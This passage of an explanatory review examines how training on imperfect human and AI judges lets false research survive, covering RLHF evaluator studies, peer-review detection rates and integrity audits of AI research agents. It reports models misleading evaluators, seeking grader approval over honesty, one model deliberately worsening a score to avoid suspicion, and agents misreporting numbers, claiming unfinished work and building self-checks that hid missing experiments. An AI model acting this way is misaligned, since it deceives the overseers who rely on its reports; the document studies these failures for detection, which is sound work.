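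*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether errors survive training against human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on human approval. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

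The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in its set. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

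The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computer science or electronics students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose and the evaluators' judgement got worse.

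| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Detection rate for wrong outputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The detection rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The trained model's errors were therefore harder to see on the same questions, as in the middle case of the opening example.

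The evaluators' comments suggest how errors got past them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing, and it no longer contradicted itself within an argument. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3%. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

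Some features of the design make it hard to generalise from these numbers. Few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and after one kind of training they did worse than chance. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests is likely to produce programs that pass only easy tests. The programming result also rests on ten students, and the change in individual students' error rates after training was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues point out that they tested only two domains, didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and asked only for a verdict of right or wrong. More time or better feedback might have helped.

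In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tested a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

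### Models that aim for the grader's approval

All of this can happen even if a model has not learned that a judge scores its work. But a model that has learned how its work is scored could infer what the grader will reward, even in situations that did not appear in training. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the task well behave identically whenever good work earns the reward.

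In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders and users to test which of the two the models try to please. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party for each model.

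They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

The effect extended from coding style to honesty. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would score well.

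A reward-seeker might also hide its cheating from a judge. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it, because a perfect score would "look suspicious if anyone checks".

The o3 results may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), a participant in an AI safety course, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 and reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that it did not replicate. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The two results are compatible because the models and their training differ, but reward-seeking is evidently not an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

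Such differences may come partly from how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

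The variety of training environments might affect which habits survive. Suppose a training run has 10,000 rounds, split equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 rounds of reinforcement if there are ten environments, but only ten rounds if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 rounds either way. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

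When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually add training examples in which the wrong lesson and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a model that seeks reward will score well on the new examples too if it correctly guesses what the grader wants. Adding them might stop narrow tricks while strengthening the general habit of trying to please the grader.

### When training on verdicts improves the work

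Training on imperfect verdicts often improves true quality, at least for a while. In the gold-model experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would keep most of the benefit. Finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the reward, because the reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. As a rule of thumb for developers who lack such a measure, Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

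Which errors survive also depends on how the judge scores the work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by pass or fail on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

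The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, and in half of the training cases the model had nothing planted in it. The auditor's quality score reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, while its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the reward did not target realism directly. The cases with nothing planted were necessary to keep false alarms low, because inventing a finding in them reduced the auditor's reward. The researchers could create these cases because they controlled what each model was hiding, but nobody can do the same with open research questions, because the answers are unknown.

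Fresh labels help with errors that emerge during training. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived assumes that developers choose in advance which answers to label, knowing nothing about their quality. A developer who keeps labelling the current model's outputs can look for the errors that training has recently made more common.

In the opening example, a thorough check of 100 randomly chosen accepted papers would find about 14 false ones before training and 28 afterwards. This would reveal that accepted papers had become less reliable, which the fall in rejections had hidden. If the developer used the findings to retrain the judge, and it then caught 90% of papers with the wrong dataset, 30 of the 730 papers it accepted would be false, or about 4%. Further training might favour a third kind of error, so the developer would have to keep repeating the check.

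In the thorough check, the checkers must also be able to recognise a wrong dataset, perhaps from the records of each run. If they miss it, as the judge does, they will label those papers as sound, and the retrained judge will keep rewarding the error.

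## How often human experts catch false research

Medical journals have measured how many errors experts notice by planting errors in manuscripts and sending the manuscripts to peer reviewers. These are researchers in the field who read a paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it.

### Planted errors

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the nine.

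Two experiments from 1998 gave similar results. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, 420 reviewers received a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of about two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number. In the other experiment, by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers read an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

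Reviewers can miss most of a paper's errors and still reject it. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the BMJ trial, found that untrained reviewers caught an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in a test paper, yet 76% recommended rejecting it. But the test papers had unusually many major errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of nine is about 95%. A paper with a single major error, such as a detector tested on the wrong answers, would get past that reviewer 71% of the time.

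Three such reviewers would together catch the single error about 64% of the time, again assuming independence. In practice, some errors are much harder to see than others, so extra reviewers help less than this. BMJ reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those about a study's context.

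Training helped the BMJ reviewers a little. Some attended a workshop and others studied a package on their own. Afterwards the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%). Every test paper was flawed, so the trial could not show whether training would also have led reviewers to reject sound papers more often.

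A later review of ten trials, Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews, though most of the evidence was of low certainty. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist barely changed how completely authors reported their work.

These experiments come from medicine, and most are about twenty years old or more. Machine-learning conferences have instead mostly measured whether reviewers agree. NeurIPS, one of the largest, gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Some of that disagreement is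 about taste rather than correctness. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

### Invented references

Some false claims get published even though anyone could disprove them in a minute. In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an automated search for references to nonexistent papers. The search covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

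The rate of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Some papers contain several, so the share of affected papers is lower. That share rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

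The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have been published. Topaz and colleagues did not establish the cause. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* lists two other possible causes from their letter: paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated papers) and changes in which journals the database covers.

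The audit counts the invented references that got past reviewers and editors, but nobody knows how many they removed before publication, so it gives no detection rate. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz explained that the invented references are correctly formatted, fit the paper's subject, carry plausible dates and bear the names of real researchers in the field, which may be why reviewers and editors miss them. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. Topaz also pointed to earlier findings that about a quarter of the references in medical papers contain some error, which suggests that reviewers don't routinely look references up.

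Topaz had made the same mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary. Because he knew that chatbots invent sources, he checked every reference through several rounds of revision. A journal editor then queried a reference that turned out not to exist.

Reviewers catch cruder cases. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers* describes a study of brain activity whose reference list included made-up titles and co-authors called "Jane Doe". A reviewer noticed and recommended a strong reject. The authors corrected the list, but withdrew the paper after more errors turned up.

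### Judges who have already studied the question

Experts might catch more false research if they had already spent months on the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues used such experts as graders for two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. They gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked one of the paper's authors to grade the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have drifted from the kind a model was built for.

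The graders scored the attempts 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rated their certainty in these scores at 4 and 5 out of 5.

Some of their objections were to claims that went beyond the evidence. In the second project, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general statement with an example. Most of the reviewers in Baxt's experiment missed a similar kind of error. In the first project, the grader, David Africa, thought the choice of data was poorly justified and one of the measures might be circular.

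The study had only two papers, both bad, so it cannot give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The papers were also easy to dislike because both graders found the prose very hard to follow, even after the researchers asked the agents for a more readable version, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

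Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. In five cases, a subagent (a copy working on part of the project) made up or misdescribed a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time. A clearly written paper with one hidden error would have been a harder test for the graders.

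This kind of judging also takes days of an expert's time per paper, and it requires someone who has already worked out an answer. For the research that developers most want from AI, such a person usually won't exist.

### Questioning the author

An editor who has not studied the problem can still ask the author about it. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR, tried this in August 2026 with ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* that one author withdrew the paper, another was too busy to talk, and a third booked a call but did not appear. Shah spoke to the other seven, asking first about basics, such as what problem the paper addressed and where the text supported a claim in the abstract, and then about technical details.

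| Result of the interview | Papers |
|---|---|
| Author answered everything | 1 |
| Author explained the main ideas but struggled with details | 3 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |

Two of the three authors in the last row seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers, and the third could not find support in the paper for several key results in its abstract. Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers, and an AI-text detector rated both emails as entirely AI-written. Another author, while explaining an analysis, unwittingly described p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

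Shah found a serious error in a main conclusion of the one paper whose author had answered every question. The author admitted the error, and TMLR invited a corrected version. So the interviews measured how well authors understood their work rather than whether it was correct. The sample was small, informal and drawn entirely from papers that editors already thought poor, so it is weak evidence about TMLR's submissions in general.

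Shah and colleagues have since tried to automate the questioning with a test called greCAPTCHA. It generates questions from a paper and a statement of what the author contributed, and the author answers them under supervision. In a trial, 31 researchers took the test once on a paper of their own and once on an unfamiliar paper. A score on someone's own paper was higher than a score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiple-choice questions were nearly useless, because people could find the answers by searching the PDF. One participant had asked an AI to explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. But the test misjudged at least 20% of cases, so it might fail one genuine author in five.

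These tests are useful because a person who did the research can usually explain it, while a person who had a chatbot write the paper often can't. A fluent explanation is much weaker evidence when the author is an AI. The agent behind the lie-detector paper could answer all of Shah's basic questions from the text alone. It would describe a test on new answers whether it had loaded the wrong file by mistake or was lying.

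An interview could still help with an AI author if the answers commit it to something that a judge can check, such as which file held the new answers or what the detector would do on a particular answer. The judge would learn from the explanation where to look, but would catch false research by checking. An interview can also test the person who submits an AI's paper. Shah and colleagues say greCAPTCHA measures the capacity to verify, meaning whether someone knows enough to critically assess the work they put their name to. A company might reasonably want to know that about the employee who signs off on an agent's safety research.

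### Time and volume

According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers at the BMJ spent just under two hours on each paper, whether or not they had been trained. That is enough time to read a paper closely but not to repeat its experiments.

The number of papers is growing much faster than the number of people able to read them. ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) reports that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

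Editors have responded by rejecting more papers without review. At TMLR, the share rose from about 6% in 2023 to about 53% in 2026. At the computational linguistics journal TACL, it reaches two thirds in some months, mostly because of formatting violations. Ehud Reiter, one of TACL's editors-in-chief, writes in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026) that an editor judging a paper on its content spends 10 to 15 minutes on it. He worries about wrongly rejecting good papers, because unusual papers are more likely than routine ones to fail this quick check and may be more valuable.

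Submitting many false papers also directly raises the chance that at least one is accepted. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false papers, and their verdicts on different papers are independent. Someone who submits one false paper has a 10% chance of getting it accepted, while someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. This strategy works better when reviewing is noisier, and the additional papers then make reviewing even noisier. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a company could do the same with papers by its own AI system and report only the acceptances.

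### Polish and persuasion

Readers can currently recognize many AI papers by their poor writing. Reiter finds that the sentences in AI-written submissions are often fine but the paragraphs don't form a coherent account. Partly for this reason, TMLR made clear communication a condition of acceptance in August 2026. The rule probably filters out a lot of bad work today. But if developers trained a model on TMLR's decisions, its papers would become easier to read whether or not they became more accurate, and editors would lose one of their quickest ways to spot bad work.

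Software that detects AI writing has a similar limitation, since either an AI or a person may write a sound paper or a false one. Its results also depend on its settings. In NeurIPS's 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more for AI text was 42.7% with one setting and 12.7% with another. Reiter considers it bad practice to reject a paper based only on a detector's result, and a person at TACL checks every case.

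Readers may also check work less carefully when it looks finished or comes from a tool that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Topaz's commentary may be an example, although he was looking for the kind of error he missed. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues described earlier, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, so lack of effort is not the whole explanation.

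A model can also argue for its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

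Those participants were members of the public talking about politics, with no particular reason to look for mistakes. A reviewer knows the field and has been asked to find faults, so the effect on expert judgement of research is probably smaller. Expertise helps less when there are too many claims to check, because a reviewer with two hours cannot check a hundred specific claims any more than a member of the public can. The BMJ's reviewers missed about 70% of major errors in papers that nobody had optimised to persuade them.

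### What helps

The clearest gains come from having software do simple checks instead of human readers. Topaz wants publishers to run every manuscript's references through software before peer review, and says the obstacles are cost and established routines rather than technology. His team's system was 91% accurate, so someone still has to confirm what it flags. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, has begun using software to pick out suspicious references, which senior reviewers then look up. The organisers reject a paper if they confirm that a reference was invented, and may also reject its authors' other submissions. ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without review.

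In the threshold formula, such a check raises both the detection rate and the penalty for one kind of falsehood, and it takes little of reviewers' time. It doesn't affect either value for other kinds. An author, or a model in training, could pass the check by citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and someone would have to read the cited paper to find that out.

Spending more time on each paper may help reviewers catch errors that software can't find by looking something up. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or around three hours each including the interviews, and used a language model to help him understand them. Through that reading, he found the error in the paper whose author had answered every question. This is one case, and Shah thinks the method would be hard to extend to TMLR's current volume.

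TMLR has therefore also limited how much people can submit. Since July 2026, someone who writes only single-author papers can submit two a year, with higher limits for joint work and for active reviewers. The journal has not published an effect on detection. By the earlier arithmetic, if reviewers catch 90% of false papers, cutting the number of attempts from 20 to two lowers the chance of getting at least one past them from 88% to 19%. Developers cannot limit attempts this way when they train a model on reviewers' verdicts, because training depends on many attempts.

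## Checking a paper against its code, logs and data

Peer reviewers usually see only the paper. An AI agent also leaves behind the code it wrote, the files its experiments produced and logs of what it ran. A judge can compare the paper with these records, or run the code again.

How much this check reveals depends on what went wrong. Suppose a judge receives three versions of the lie-detector paper. In the first, the agent made up the 95%. In the second, its script tested the detector on the original answers instead of new ones. In the third, the agent trained the same detector 20 times, tested each copy on new answers and reported only the highest score.

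| What the judge has | Made-up figure | Test on the original answers | Luckiest of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Code as well | Little, since the code may be sound | The script names the wrong file | Little, unless the script repeats the run |
| Logs as well | No run produced 95% | The log names the file that the script loaded | 19 other runs with lower scores |
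| A fresh run as well | A different figure | 95% again | Probably a lower figure |

Rerunning the code repeats the wrong-file error because the script loads the same file again. To catch the error, the judge has to notice the file name or test the detector on other data.

### What logs and code add

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much these records help. They studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write them up. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answers online.

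They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, choosing a measure that makes the results look better, and reporting only the best of many results. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to pick out the faulty ones, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together.

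| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone → with logs and code | False alarm rate, paper alone → with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Flattering measure | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Only the best result | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

When the judge saw only the paper, it flagged sound and faulty projects almost equally often, and its overall accuracy was 51%. If 200 of 1,000 papers were false, about 19% of the papers it passed would be false, compared with 20% of the full batch. When the judge also saw the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. In the same batch, about 7% of the papers it passed would then be false. It would catch 157 false papers but also reject 240 sound ones.

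The logs were particularly useful for detecting faults of choice, such as picking an easy benchmark, and the code for detecting faults of implementation. The judge's instructions described the fault to look for, which gave it an advantage. The researchers also had to plant some faults, especially leaked data, by editing the code and logs. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a light model even in 2025, and a current model would probably detect more faults from the same files.

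Some faults appeared without anyone planting them. In one experiment the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a method tested properly could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, which would look excellent to a reader who didn't know about the flipped labels. In these runs it had used a smaller sample of the data or generated its own, and it sometimes left this out of the paper.

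*MLR-Bench* (2025) tested AI systems on a larger set of 201 research tasks from workshops at major machine-learning conferences. It reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. Like the results from Luo and colleagues, this figure describes the agents of 2025. It also combines invented results with results that are invalid for other reasons.

### 135 papers on open problems

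*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents on harder problems. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a better way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. About half of the problems are exploratory, with no single score to maximise.

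Each scientist also set out what a successful paper would have to show. An AI agent turned these conditions into a task description and a checklist, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The agents attempting the problems received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition on the checklist. They had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the problems, a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Lee and colleagues relaunched an agent up to five times if it judged its work unfinished.

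Each submission then faced three gates:

- **Integrity:** the paper is honest about the work, so its numbers match the logs and its account of the method matches the code.
- **Completeness:** the submission contains everything the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the conditions that the scientist set.

A submission passed a gate only if it satisfied every item on the gate's checklist. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each submission four times, and an item counted as satisfied if at least three gradings agreed.

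Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 passed all three gates. The judge failed 114 on integrity. Only one of the other 21 was complete, and no paper met all of its scientist's conditions.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity items satisfied | Other items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
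| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The integrity gate is strict. It had about 18 items per paper, so an agent that satisfied each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about two thirds of the time. But none of the 90 papers from the six agents without a pass satisfied even 90% of the integrity items.

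The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Cruder faults were less common. Agents used held-out test data during development in 23 cases, misreported the results of the method they were comparing against in 15, and presented a number typed into the code as a computed result in two. A single paper could have several of these faults.

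Many of the false claims were close to the truth. One agent wrote that it had trained for 400 passes through the data when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when it had run nine. Someone reading only the paper would have no reason to doubt either number.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the runs, sampled from 105, to see why the agents had not caught such problems themselves. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either taking a limited test as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission.

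Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings each, but its launch script left out one setting for all four. The model then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 complete while four were missing. The model kept relying on that program in later reviews of its work.

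### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6-Astra graded its own papers as well as its competitors', and it gave its own the most passes. Its four gradings differed on integrity for only 11 of the 135 papers, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, since the model could have made the same mistake each time.

Lee and colleagues checked the judge against the scientists, who each read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It also agreed with about 80% of the weaknesses that they would raise as reviewers and that the checklist covered. Because this comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, it measures how often the judge finds the faults they find, but gives little information about false alarms. Lee and colleagues also did not ask the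 scientists to compare the papers with the logs and code, so the comparison is a weak test of the judge's integrity verdicts.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested those verdicts with a second judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and checklist, and passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six of the same 30. The two judges disagreed on eight papers, of which Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven. Both found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's, and the most in those by the three agents whose models anyone can download.

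Compared with GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. This could be favouritism, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant, and the two judges ran in different software with different access to files. No human expert settled the disputed cases, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. The ranking of the three groups did not change in this small sample, but another judge could find a number of failures quite different from 114.

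### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

When a paper's numbers contradict its records, the agent may have invented results or misreported real ones. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, mostly settings such as thresholds, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the result that the paper described.

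That left 53 unsupported numbers, of which 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real numbers from the wrong source. Some papers gave the new method the score of the method it was meant to beat. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several, or a standard deviation as an error.

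The lie-detector paper has the same fault. Checking whether misattributed numbers favour the agent's method more often than they hurt it could help tell honest slips from numbers picked because they looked better. Honest slips should do both about equally often.

### Tracing one number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that tries to trace each number in a paper to the result it describes. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model. One agent's paper, for instance, reports that a measure of entropy rises to 0.8749 bits, and the program checks this in four steps:

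1. It extracts the number along with the surrounding 160 characters of text. For a number in a table, it uses the caption and the row and column labels.
2. It searches the files that the experiments produced for values that round to 0.8749, ignoring the agent's notes and code. Here it finds two.
3. It scores each match by how many words its label shares with the text. The better match has the value 0.87487 and the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, and the threshold is 0.12.
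4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. If a decoy scored as high as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence. None does, so the program certifies the number.

The score in the third step is:

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

where C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E is the set in the label and file path of the match. If C has ten words, E has six and they share four, the score is 4/√(12 × 10), or about 0.37. Dividing by the combined number of words prevents long, general labels from matching everything.

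A paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the program did not certify it because the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11. The human annotators had independently labelled the number as coming from the wrong source.

Searching the files for the number alone would have accepted 0.1000, because a misattributed number is by definition somewhere in the files. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this kind of search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files contain so many values that invented numbers would usually pass too. When the researchers searched for decoy numbers, 88% matched a value in the files.

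This complicates the estimate of four in five. If all 53 unsupported numbers had been invented, and each had an 88% chance of matching something in the files, about 47 would have matched, and 47 did. The share of matches alone therefore doesn't show whether the numbers were misattributed or invented. What they matched is better evidence. Only a few matched something unrelated, such as the time a step took, and most of the rest matched a related run or measure. That is harder to explain by chance, so misattribution was probably the more common fault.

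The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number, along with the number's three best matches, and asked it to judge whether the number was traceable. The table compares the methods on the same 211 numbers. A number counts as flagged if the method did not accept it.

| Method | Detection rate (53 unsupported numbers) | False alarm rate (158 supported numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the number | 6% | 0% |
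| Tracing program | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% |

The tracing program is much better at confirming numbers than at exposing false ones. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. On papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the program certified only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were fine. The sample included extra certified numbers, so the false alarm rate across all numbers would be nearer 65%.

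Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed almost all the sound numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. Of the numbers that the researchers had not used to tune either method, 52 passed both, and 51 of those were traceable, so people could spend their time checking the rest.

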